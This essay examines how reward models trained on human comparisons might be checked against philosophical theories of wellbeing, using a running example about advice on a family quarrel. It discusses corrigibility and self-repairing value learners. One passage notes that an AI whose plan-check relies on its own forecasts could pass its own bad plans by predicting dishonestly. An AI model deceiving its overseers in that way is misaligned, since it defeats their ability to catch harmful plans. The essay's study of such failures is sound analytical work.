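# Checking what AI systems learn to value against theories of human wellbeing

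## What a learned value model is and what could correct it

A learned value model is any representation of what is better or worse that an AI system acquires from human choices, ratings or judgements. Such models shape much of how chat assistants respond. People compare pairs of replies, a program uses the comparisons to score replies, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Wellbeing, or welfare, means what is good for a person for its own sake. People often, but not always, approve of what is good for them, so an assistant that learns from their approval may serve them badly.

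Finding such failures requires an external standard, meaning a theory or measure of wellbeing whose support does not come from the data that trained the value model. A check compares the model's scores with that standard. A correction changes the model, its training data or its use because a check found a conflict. Whether checks or corrections can work depends a good deal on what the learned scores measure.

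### From comparisons to scores

The most common learned value model is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first take a language model that only continues text and train it to answer questions. They then collect human comparisons between replies and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a single number. Finally, the assistant generates replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant towards the higher-scoring ones. Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of this later training, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Developers still rely heavily on human comparisons for tasks without such solutions, such as giving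 advice about a family quarrel.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has fallen out with her sister and asks whether to cut her off. One reply validates her, saying that she deserves respect and that distance sounds healthy. The other challenges her by asking what her sister would say happened and whether one quarrel is reason enough to cut her off. A hundred raters read both replies, and 70 prefer the validating one.

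Most reward models convert votes like these into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r_V$ for the score of the validating reply and $r_C$ for the score of the challenging one. The formula gives the probability that a rater prefers validation as

$$P(V \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_V}}{e^{r_V}+e^{r_C}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_V-r_C)}}.$$

Setting this probability to 0.7 and solving gives $r_V - r_C = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. This gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks validation. An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90–10 split would give about 2.2. Only the difference between scores has meaning, because scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the votes as well as scores of 100.85 and 100. No score therefore marks the point where a reply becomes good enough or harmful.

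In practice, developers train a neural network to minimize the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over a whole collection of pairs, rather than solving for one pair at a time. Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function on the right of the formula above. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes a recent example that starts with a language model with 72 billion parameters, adds a small component that outputs one number, and makes a single training pass through the human comparisons. The report calls the resulting score a "proxy metric" for quality, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The network also has to score replies that no rater has read. If raters have tended to prefer warm agreement in many other quarrels, it will probably score warm agreement highly in this one too.

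Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. Lambert treats this as another way to reach the same optimum, so the assistant still learns a value model, though an implicit one.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour instead of ratings. An algorithm observes what people do and infers the goals that would make their behaviour sensible. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that many different goals fit the same behaviour. The inference therefore needs contestable assumptions about how rational people are.

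The last training step can magnify the 0.85 gap. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes the usual objective, which is to maximize the expected score minus a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model. At the exact optimum, the odds of validation against challenge equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. Suppose the assistant begins equally likely to give either reply. With $\beta = 1$, it ends up validating 70% of the time, in line with the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, and the 30 dissenting raters have almost no effect on what the assistant does. Real training stops short of the optimum and involves far more than two replies, so this arithmetic shows only the direction of the effect. If a developer instead uses the reward model to pick the best of several drafts, the size of the gap doesn't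 matter. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that this use requires only the order of the scores, and validation always ranks above challenge.

### What the gap leaves out

The 70 raters may have only mildly liked the validating reply while the 30 thought it a disaster, but each vote counts the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this as a problem of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not part of the reward model's input. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and hurts the poorer ones a lot.

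The same thing can happen with the sister. Suppose the raters stand for a hundred women in her position, and that validation would benefit 70 of them by one unit each and harm the other 30 by five units each. The average effect is a loss of 0.8 units, yet the score gap is 0.85 in favour of validation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. That ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit.

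The gap also doesn't show why the raters split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets and found real divergence in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, though dissent is usually treated as noise around a shared opinion. In a sample sorted by cause, most of the disagreement came from taste in length, format or complexity, or from prompts that allowed more than one reading, and less came from outright errors. Developers also commonly reduce each pair to its majority verdict before training, which would record the woman's question as a plain win for validation. Even the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on all the votes separated the replies in divided pairs about as decisively as those in pairs where raters agreed, although keeping every vote should in principle preserve the split.

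Some patterns of preference do not fit on a single scale. For example, a third reply might only ask what the quarrel was about. If most raters prefer validation to challenge, challenge to the question, and the question to validation, no three numbers can reproduce their choices.

The most important omission for wellbeing is that the raters were not asked what is good for the user as a whole. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters typically make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, such as how well a reply follows an instruction. The hundred raters have never met the sister and will not find out whether the two women are speaking a year later. They supply approval, a favourable rating given at or near the time of the interaction. The gap of 0.85 is therefore equally compatible with the challenging reply or the validating reply being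 better for the woman. The validating reply could be better because the sister may have been cruel for years, and 70 raters may have picked that up from the message. A conflict with some theory of wellbeing would not by itself show that the raters were wrong.

### Four accounts of what is good for a person

Philosophers use "wellbeing" more broadly than clinics do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person. The entry distinguishes this from moral goodness, since a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. It sorts theories into three standard families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Happiness research relies heavily on a fourth idea, life satisfaction.

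Hedonism is the view that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are, and John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are better in kind than others. To judge which reply was better for the woman, a hedonist would consider both her relief tonight and how she feels over the following months and years.

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Versions differ over which wants count. The simplest counts whatever she wants now; others count desires over her whole life, or give priority to desires about its overall shape, or ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. This family lies closest to the learned scores, though the distance is still large, because the votes record what strangers liked to read. The woman herself may want both to hear that she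 is right and to have her sister at her wedding. (Whether preferences are a sound measure of welfare at all is a dispute in its own right.)

Objective list theories name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people and do not reduce to pleasure or to getting what one wants. Perfectionists say these goods belong on the list because they develop human nature, while other list theorists offer no single explanation. Hybrid versions add that a good benefits someone only if she enjoys or wants it. A bond with a sister could well be on such a list. So could autonomy, which would give weight to the woman making up her own mind.

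According to life-satisfaction theories, a person fares well to the extent that she judges her life to be going well. The philosopher L. W. Sumner defended a theory of this type in 1996. These theories resemble the desire theories that count only wants about one's life as a whole, and they have the practical advantage that psychologists already collect such judgements by questionnaire. Life satisfaction is like a rater's approval in that both are favourable verdicts that someone reports, but a person reporting life satisfaction is judging her own life, while a rater is judging a paragraph of advice.

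### Wellbeing among the possible targets

AI researchers use "alignment" for the aim of making a system act in accordance with human values. "Values" can mean quite different things, so this aim involves a choice that the phrase leaves unstated. Gabriel distinguishes six meanings. The first two columns below follow his list, and the third applies it to the quarrel.

| Target | What the system does | The woman's question |
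|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Gives the yes or no she asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Helps with what she wants from asking, perhaps settling a doubt |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows she prefers | Gives the kind of reply she has gone back to before |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Gives the reply she would choose knowing her sister's side, and without reasoning badly |
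| Interest or wellbeing | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Gives the reply after which her life goes better |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Also considers what she owes her sister |

Wellbeing is the fifth target. Gabriel's phrase "objectively speaking" suggests an objective list theory, but a hedonist or a desire theorist could define wellbeing differently. Gabriel himself goes beyond wellbeing. An act such as theft can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, and he argues for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, partly because he worries that some people would otherwise impose their values on others.

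An ordinary reward model does not fit the table exactly, but it is closest to revealed preferences. The difference is that it mostly summarizes the choices of people other than the one who receives the advice. More votes alone would not move it further down the table. Gabriel writes that getting from the preferences people show to the ones they would have if informed requires "a corrective lens or filter", and something has to determine how it corrects them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about fixes that economists and philosophers have proposed, such as setting aside choices made under addiction or removing the effects of bias. Each fix relies on a concept of what is good or reasonable that the preferences themselves do not contain.

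An external standard, then, can hardly be free of human judgement, and it does not need to be. Gabriel grants that nobody can observe wellbeing directly. Philosophers, psychologists and economists can still argue about what makes lives go well and gather evidence on it. A check requires only that the support for the standard come from somewhere other than the comparisons under examination. Asking the same hundred raters which reply is *better for her* might return much the same 70–30 split. Following up women who received one reply or the other would provide new evidence.

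### Alarm, second source, replacement

Adopting a theory of wellbeing does not settle how to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still reject all paternalism, which is overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. A theory could play at least three roles as a standard for a learned value model, and the roles differ greatly in how much they require of it.

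The most limited use of the standard is to flag cases for human review. Developers score the same replies by both measures, and people examine the pairs on which the two disagree. If the standard ranks the challenging reply to the woman higher, her case is flagged, and no score changes until someone has looked at it. The standard needs only to rank the two replies, and a false alarm mainly wastes a reviewer's time, though conflicts that the standard misses stay hidden. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) does something similar with a social standard instead of a welfare one. It tested whether five well-regarded reward models favour socially desirable replies, and used a wider pool of 27 models to see whether a high rank on a common benchmark predicts the result. Better models were not always less biased, which the benchmark alone would not have shown.

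Developers can also treat a standard as a second source of evidence and weigh it with the learned scores. Suppose the standard favours the challenging reply by one point, while the raters favour the other reply by 0.85. If developers give the standard weight $w$ and the raters' gap weight $1-w$, the combined score favours challenge once $w$ exceeds about 0.46. The difficulty is the units. The raters' 0.85 is a logarithm of odds, while the standard's one point might be a point on a life-satisfaction questionnaire, and neither number determines how to convert one into the other. Developers would also need some idea of how reliable each source is *about wellbeing*, which they cannot get from the votes.

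In the most ambitious role, that of a replacement target, the standard's scores replace the raters' comparisons in training the assistant. This removes the errors specific to approval, but it also discards anything the raters noticed that the theory doesn't account for, such as signs in the woman's message that her sister is dangerous. The training arithmetic is the same as before. If the standard wrongly favours the challenging reply by 0.85, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the assistant at the optimum challenges her about 4,800 times for each time it validates her.

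## Philosophical arguments for and against a standard beyond preferences

If getting what one prefers were the same as faring well, developers would have little use for an external standard, because they could improve a learned value model just by measuring preferences better. Many economists work on roughly this assumption, partly because it spares them from telling people what is good for them. Philosophers have long collected cases against it, involving false belief, weakness of will, adaptation to deprivation, and desires about matters remote from one's own life. Desire theorists can answer some of these cases far more easily than others.

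### How a satisfied preference can fail its holder

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister wants to cut her off because she believes the sister told their parents about her debts, when in fact a cousin told them. Cutting the sister off would satisfy the woman's preference but gain her nothing. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends a theory that counts only informed preferences, meaning those that people can form with accurate information and careful judgement about their options. The theory excludes the woman's preference because it rests on a false belief about her sister. Even a theorist who counts people's actual preferences could reply that satisfying this one would frustrate others that matter more to the woman, such as her wish to keep the relatives who are loyal to her.

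Weakness of will is different, because the person may have all the relevant information. The woman has resolved to stop sending her sister angry messages at night, and at midnight she sends another. A desire theorist can reply that people do not always choose what they prefer. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as the ranking a person reaches after considering everything she takes to bear on how much she values the options. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines this definition at length. If Hausman is right, the midnight message goes against the woman's preference. This reply saves the desire theory but makes it harder to learn her preferences from her behaviour, because a record of the message does not show whether she preferred to send it.

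Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have both stressed that people who live with deprivation often come to want less. Perhaps the sister has belittled the woman since childhood, and the woman no longer wants anything better from her. Information might change this if she had never seen a kinder family, but she might know plenty of kind sisters and still feel content with her own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so appealing to information doesn't settle which to serve. The theorist could disqualify preferences with a bad history, but would then have to explain which histories are bad. A child who grows to love the piano and a child who grows to expect contempt have both responded to their surroundings, and it is hard to explain why only the second history is bad without some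 prior idea of what is good for a child.

Derek Parfit gave the best-known case of a remote desire. He imagined meeting a stranger with a grave illness, strongly wanting him to recover, and then forgetting all about him. Years later the stranger recovers. The wish was neither ignorant nor irrational, yet it is hard to believe that its fulfilment improved the wisher's own life. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only desires about one's own life. This restricts what a desire may be about, and giving people more information would not produce that restriction. It is also unclear which desires qualify, since a mother's wish that her grown children make up their quarrel seems to be about both her life and theirs. Fumagalli accepts that such cases are contested but denies that they refute the theory, because people's informed preferences often concern their own welfare.

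Remote desires, which are about things outside the desirer's own life, deserve more attention with reward models than they get in economics. A shopper eats the loaf she picks, but a rater who picks a validating reply has a preference about a stranger's life. Satisfying that preference does nothing for the rater's own life, and on a desire theory it benefits the stranger only if the stranger happens to want the same thing.

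### Informed preferences and how to find them

Information alone therefore corrects preferences based on false beliefs, but it corrects adaptive preferences only where ignorance sustains them. Desire theorists need further conditions for the remaining cases, and they must also decide how much information is enough.

The most demanding version of the theory is based on what a person would want with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Someone who knew every plot would have no use for a detective novel, so careful versions are based on what the fully informed person would want for her actual, less informed self. Critics reply that the informed person would be so different from the actual one that her wishes might carry no authority. Fumagalli also cites a worry about circularity. If complete information includes the true theory of welfare, the test establishes only that what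 is good for a person is what she would want if she knew what was good for her. He rejects the demanding version and requires less information and reasoning, in amounts that can vary with the person and the choice. This makes the theory more realistic, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

Economists have developed methods, called preference purification, that reconstruct a person's informed preferences by removing supposed mistakes from her observed choices. Infante and colleagues describe a version meant for doctors. A patient who is now unconscious has previously answered survey questions about gambles over her future health, and her answers contradict one another. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting her answers with cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose that allows for distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses. The doctor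 then replaces the estimated distortions with the values implied by expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. The doctor acts on the resulting preferences, which the patient never stated.

A developer could treat ratings in the same way by estimating how strongly flattery sways raters and subtracting the effect. The arithmetic would be easy, but the developer would first have to decide that flattery's influence on raters is a distortion and that the influence of kindness is not.

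### The objection from the inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification makes a false assumption about people. One of their examples is a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between receiving a coffee mug and receiving various sums of money. Other students were given a mug and then chose whether to sell it back for the same sums. Either way, a student would leave with a mug or with money. The median value was \$3.12 among those choosing and \$7.12 among those selling. The gap is difficult to defend as rational, but we can't tell from it whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low.

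Some choices do contain clear mistakes. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different tariffs, a household that pays more than it needs to is making a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. There is no such ranking for the mug. An economist who claims to correct the students' valuations must assume that each student already has a stable underlying valuation, which psychological factors distort when the student expresses it. Infante and colleagues describe this view of a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

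They test this idea with a thought experiment set in a cafeteria. Joe, an ordinary man, takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cream cake or fruit, and would pay a little extra for it. SuperReasoner has exactly the same feelings as Joe, but has all available information and perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really prefers, wherever the cake is. SuperReasoner knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still has to weigh health against enjoyment. They know of no argument that a formula for doing so must exist. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without reasoning badly. If a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and nobody could discover it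 by studying Joe.

Psychologists often divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues think it is also a mistake to treat the slow system as the inner agent. The slow system evolved later, on top of the fast one, and seems mostly to help when automatic processing runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason why it should produce consistent preferences by itself.

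Hausman replied in 2016 that purification needs no inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar, knows that the binges harm her and regrets them straight afterwards. It seems safe to conclude from her other attitudes that she would skip the binges if she were fully rational, and an observer can find out about those attitudes without supposing a second person inside her. The reply doesn't help with Joe, who has no regrets in either direction, so Hausman's example shows that purification is sometimes possible but not how often.

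Fumagalli makes the more general point that conditions of information and consistency apply to preferences themselves, however a person formed them. He relies on a method from the economists Bernheim and Rangel. Under their rule, cake is better for Joe than fruit if he never picks fruit when cake is available. If his choice changes with some irrelevant circumstance, the rule leaves the two unranked, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable misunderstanding of what was on offer. Joe's choice does change this way, so the rule doesn't rank cake and fruit for him. If a single student valued the mug at both \$3.12 and \$7.12, the method could set those figures as the bounds on its value to her.

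On this view, the critics are right about Joe in many respects, but his case isn't typical. Bernheim grants that the method may not distinguish much where inconsistency is pervasive. Fumagalli thinks it rarely is, and he points to experiments in which people willingly revised circular preferences once they noticed them. He also argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". This claim is circular if the payoffs consist in satisfying informed preferences, and otherwise it relies on a standard other than preference. He could answer that the payoffs are the person's own goals, but somebody would still have to determine which of her goals concern her welfare.

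Fumagalli holds that welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences. Hausman holds that preferences, however well informed, are only evidence of welfare, and good evidence only when people are pursuing their own benefit and judge it well. The practical difference for a reward model is smaller than it looks, because on either view the raw votes of a hundred raters about the sister can be wrong about the woman's welfare. Hausman and Fumagalli disagree about whether the corrected answer must be something she herself would prefer.

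### Preferences too vague to measure

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) raises a problem that would remain even if economists had perfect methods and the right theory of rationality. She imagines someone comparing three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Suppose he picks whichever flat wins on more of the three features. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so his preferences run in a circle. An estate agent who charged a fee for each change of mind could take his money indefinitely. This is one reason to think that rationality requires him to settle on a consistent ranking, and Thoma grants that it does.

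She argues that the fallacy is to conclude that his welfare already has a precise ranking for economists to find. Rationality requires him to settle on *some* consistent ranking but doesn't determine which one. His own desires may not determine it either, because he may never have formed a view on how many square metres make up for ten more minutes on a train. He may not be indifferent between C and D, because then he would have to prefer even a slightly larger flat in D's building to C, and there may be a whole range of sizes over which he has no settled view. Until he makes up his mind, there may be no fact about which flat is better for him by his own standards.

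Thoma sees two ways to avoid the fallacy. Economists can use methods, such as Bernheim and Rangel's, that leave some options unranked. Or they can impose precision on objective grounds, but then they are measuring something different and giving up, at least in part, the aim of deferring to people about their own good. But an objective theory would not automatically be more precise, because someone who lists friendship and autonomy as separate goods also has to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

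The woman's case may well be of this kind. She wants her sister in her life and she wants to be treated with respect, but she may have no settled view of how much of one to trade for the other. A reward model still gives each reply a score, so it always ranks one above the other. The reply she reads may even help to settle her view. If validation leads her to care more about respect, she may later judge that validation was the better reply, but if she had read the challenge instead, she might have judged the other way. Neither judgement would then be neutral evidence about which reply to give her. Thoma's argument does not imply that most comparisons are like this. If the sister were violent, for example, the woman's existing desires would probably be enough to determine which reply is better.

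### Whether values lie beneath preferences

While economists mostly ask how to repair preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask why an AI system should treat them as basic. They observe that a preference only orders options and doesn't include the reasons for the order. People's reasons draw on concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of a decision, a person first evaluates her options separately under each concept that matters to her, then tries to weigh these evaluations against one another, and finally acts on the resulting ordering. The weighing can fail, as when someone choosing between a democracy where she may well be destitute and a secure life without political freedom finds that neither is better and that they aren't equal either.

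The model helps explain why learned preferences generalize poorly to new cases. Two raters might both prefer the reply that validates the woman, one because it is kind and the other because it is short. A system that records only their votes has no basis for predicting that they would disagree about a long, kind reply.

Even if preferences come from reasons, satisfying them could still be what makes a life go well, just as a promise can bind someone whatever her reasons for making it. A desire theorist can also base welfare on the values behind surface preferences rather than the preferences themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that preferences are an incomplete record of what people care about, and make a good case that an assistant with only that record will misjudge new situations.

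As an alternative, they propose that AI systems meet norms that suit their role and that the people affected agree on. This is not a theory of welfare. In their sketch, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what people value and helps them choose well when their options are hard to compare, without pretending to know which option is best. That fits the woman's case if there is no fact about which reply is better for her. It helps less if there is such a fact and she is about to act against it, because the norms must then determine how much her welfare counts against her wishes.

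### The charge that imitation commits a fallacy

A broader objection applies to any system that learns its values by copying people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) call this mimetic alignment in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored system would be honest because its designers built in honesty as valuable in itself, with the exceptions that moral philosophers usually allow. Hybrid systems combine an anchor with facts learned from people.

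Kim and colleagues argue that mimetic alignment commits the naturalistic fallacy, a term G. E. Moore introduced in 1903. They use it for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. A normative conclusion needs at least one normative premise. For example, "Few people tell the truth" does not entail that lying is ethical. Likewise, in the case of the quarrel, "70 of 100 raters preferred validation" does not entail that the assistant ought to validate.

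Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding the premise that machines ought to have our values makes the argument valid. They reject that premise because people cheat a little and nobody wants to have all the values they see in others. A similar premise lies behind some work with the Moral Machine, a website that gathered people's verdicts on dilemmas for driverless cars. One group of researchers combined the verdicts by Borda count, the voting rule that standard reward modelling also follows, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. The group's reasoning needs the premise that the option with the most points is the right one. Kim and colleagues reply with the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1838, where delegates decided by 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote.

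So the argument shows that value learning always relies on some normative premise, and that "copy us" is a poor one, but it doesn't rule out better premises. A developer might assume that when informed people think carefully about which reply is better for the woman, they are usually right. Neither the cheating nor the faults people see in each other would be much evidence against this assumption. The developer would be treating people's judgements as fallible evidence of what is good, rather than deducing what is good from what people do.

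The rule about premises also applies to every external standard. If a thousand people report higher life satisfaction after one kind of advice, that is a fact about their answers. It is evidence about their wellbeing only if we add the premise that life satisfaction is good for people, or at least indicates what is good for them.

It is also hard to find a standard that doesn't depend on human opinion. Kim and colleagues discuss a system that learned from the intuitions of professional ethicists, but they note evidence that ethicists' intuitions differ little from everyone else's. They prefer to derive principles from logic alone. For example, a thief takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and he could *not* get away with it, so his reasons undermine themselves when generalized. The test is ingenious,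 but it assesses whether conduct is consistent and doesn't show whether the woman's life goes better with her sister in it. Kim and colleagues also include a principle of maximizing utility, which does concern people's good, but applying it requires some account of what that good is.

### Value learners that repair themselves

One argument holds that designers may not need to supply a standard, because a value learner that starts out nearly right will find its own mistakes. Alignment researchers have argued something similar about corrigible systems, which accept correction from their overseers. A system that roughly understands what its overseer wants can work out that the overseer would want its remaining errors fixed, so it asks questions, accepts changes and helps build successors that are closer to what the overseer wants. Researchers picture the starting points from which this works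 as a basin. A system that begins anywhere inside it rolls to the bottom, so the designers need only come close. The argument against a standard extends this claim to human values in general.

Because the overseer supplies the corrections, a system that follows them faithfully can move towards distorted values if people's own values are distorted. For example, raters who enjoy being agreed with may also say, when asked, that the assistant agrees with them about the right amount.

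A toy calculation makes the point. Let $e_t$ be the error in a learned score after $t$ rounds of repair. Suppose that each round leaves a fraction $k$ of the old error and adds a new error $b$ from the judgements that guide the repair, so that

$$e_{t+1} = k\,e_t + b.$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, the error halves every round and disappears. With $b = 0.2$, it settles at $b/(1-k) = 0.4$ from any starting point. Further rounds then change nothing, so the system appears fully repaired.

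Defenders can answer that it is harder to be wrong about general principles of learning than about particular values. A learner that looks for counter-evidence and distrusts convenient conclusions might notice that warm replies win votes for bad reasons, and so reduce $b$ over time. This is plausible, and it is attractive because nobody has to pick a theory of wellbeing in advance. Yet a learner that can recognize a bad reason for approval already has a standard that did not come from approval. It might have acquired that standard from what people say when they reflect, instead of from a philosopher's theory, but the standard would serve the same purpose. The argument also includes no estimate of how wide the basin is, and a system at the bottom of the wrong basin would find as little to repair as one at the bottom of the right basin.

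### The independence dilemma

An external standard is open to a similar doubt. The usual reason for believing a theory of wellbeing is that it fits our considered judgements about which lives go well. But the value model also learned from human judgements, so the theory is not fully independent of the model it is meant to check. A theory that ignored our judgements would be independent, but nobody would have any reason to trust it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for formal theories of reasoning about values. They concede that people will ultimately have to evaluate such theories against human judgements, but think the theories still make reasoning more systematic and precise, as logic and mathematics do.

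The best-known reply is the method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. It starts from considered judgements, meaning those people make calmly, with relevant information and without a stake in the answer. One then looks for principles that fit these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, one may revise either, and the process continues until the principles and judgements cohere with each other and with whatever else one has reason to believe, including findings from psychology.

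The principle that a person fares well when her informed preferences are satisfied conflicts with the judgement that a woman who has learned to expect contempt is not faring well, even though she is content and knows the alternatives. One could drop the judgement, or amend the principle to ignore preferences that people formed when they had little. But the amended principle would also ignore the preferences of a monk who grew up poor and chose to stay poor, and he seems to be doing fine. One might therefore narrow the amendment to preferences that a person formed *because* others denied her something better, and that version would need testing on further cases. The principle that results may overturn judgements that seemed secure at the start, although all its initial support came from judgements like them.

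Thermometers are a precedent for a measure that corrects the judgements that first supported it. People had reason to trust them at first because the readings broadly agreed with what felt hot and cold. Thermometers later corrected those same feelings, for instance when a lukewarm bath feels scalding to a hand fresh from icy water. Thermometer makers could compare one instrument with another, and they had boiling water and melting ice as fixed points. The case for a measure of wellbeing is weaker because wellbeing has nothing as firm to check against. Infante and colleagues note that even people's judgements of their own life satisfaction shift with whatever has their attention at the moment, so a questionnaire can't serve as a fixed point.

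Reflective equilibrium can also leave people with consistent prejudices, because it fits principles to intuitions that may be skewed. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which morally irrelevant cues changed people's moral intuitions. People who start from different judgements may also reach different conclusions. The method therefore can't show that a theory of wellbeing is true.

Checking a reward model requires less than that, because the standard only has to be free of the errors the check is meant to catch. Someone who has time to consider the woman's case, and knows how the following year went, is much less likely than the raters were to be swayed by polished writing. Reflection does less to correct errors that raters and philosophers share. If both come from a culture that prizes independence over family, both may be too quick to recommend distance from the sister. Their verdicts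 would then agree, and the check would miss the error.

The raters' votes are judgements too, so they may sometimes be a good reason to change the theory, as when raters notice signs of danger that it leaves out. But a developer who amends the theory whenever it conflicts with the votes will end up with a theory that fits the votes, including their errors. To keep the check useful, she would have to test each amendment on judgements that were not used to train the reward model, such as those of women looking back on a quarrel of their own.

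## Theories proposed as the standard and what each would overrule

A developer checking a learned value model must choose a theory or measure of wellbeing, and the choice affects which of people's wishes the check will count as mistakes. In an early proposal, the consciousness researcher Michael Johnson (2015) hoped that science would one day explain valence, meaning how good or bad an experience feels, precisely enough to measure it. The measure could then serve as a "sanity check" on an AI's plans, even if pleasure is not all that matters to people.

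### A sanity check on plans

Researchers would first have to find the pattern in a conscious system that corresponds to pleasure. Before an AI carried out a plan, its operators would have it forecast how much of that pattern there would be with and without the plan. If the plan would leave much less, it is probably a bad idea. Suppose an AI proposes a new way to run a country's hospitals that scores well on cost and survival. If the forecast also shows patients in much more pain, the operators have a reason to stop, whatever their theory of the good life.

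Johnson also suggested, more boldly, that an exact definition of pleasure could simplify the choice of what an AI should maximize. The check doesn't need an exact definition, because even a rough measure could detect a collapse. When critics later pressed him, he said he didn't favour strictly hedonic values. He claimed only that the amount of horrific suffering in a possible world is a far better guide to its desirability than the closing price of the Dow Jones.

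The check catches only plans that reduce pleasure, so it passes plans that increase pleasure at the expense of everything else. It also relies on the AI's own forecast, so a system that predicts badly or dishonestly would pass its own bad plans. The check needs an instrument that does not exist yet. The Qualia Research Institute, a non-profit that Johnson directed, describes an accurate "valence meter" as one of its guiding goals.

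### When the measure and the person disagree

Johnson proposed a candidate measure in his manuscript *Principia Qualia*. He assumes that every conscious experience corresponds exactly to some mathematical object, and proposes that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience. The object represents the whole experience, so a symmetrical picture or tune need not be pleasant. The manuscript leaves open how to derive such an object from a brain.

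A critic on an online forum objected that symmetry is not closely connected to what pleasure and pain do. People in pain pull away, protect the injured part and ask for painkillers. The critic imagined a simple artificial agent that does all this. Its programmers could apparently make it seek either symmetrical or asymmetrical internal states, and could swap its rewards and punishments without reliably changing how symmetrical its states were. By this measure, the agent might then count as blissful while behaving like a suffering animal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a similar objection to integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness. He identified a simple network that, by the theory's formula, would be far more conscious than a human brain.

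Johnson replied that evolution ties the two together. He argued that evolved creatures would use symmetry to organize their behaviour, so breeding an agent that sought suffering would take extraordinary effort, and building one from scratch would be far harder than building a normal agent. He added that an agent running on an ordinary computer would probably have only fragments of experience. He also gave little weight to strange conclusions about unfamiliar systems, because he thought common sense about consciousness contradicts itself and every worked-out theory has to violate it somewhere.

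Only the human case matters for an assistant that gives people advice, and the reply is somewhat persuasive in that case. But the appeal to evolution supports the measure only in conditions roughly like those our ancestors lived in. A powerful AI might propose a drug or brain implant unlike anything they encountered, and that is the kind of plan operators would most want to check.

The other main objection is that nobody could test the measure when it disagrees with people's reports. *Principia Qualia* allows that an intervention might change a brain's physical states, and so its experiences, without changing the computations that produce reports. A patient could then sincerely say she felt fine while the measure indicated agony. Researchers test theories of valence by comparing them with what people say and do, and that comparison could not show that the measure was right and the patient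 wrong. A critic also asked why, on this view, anyone should expect reports to match experiences at all.

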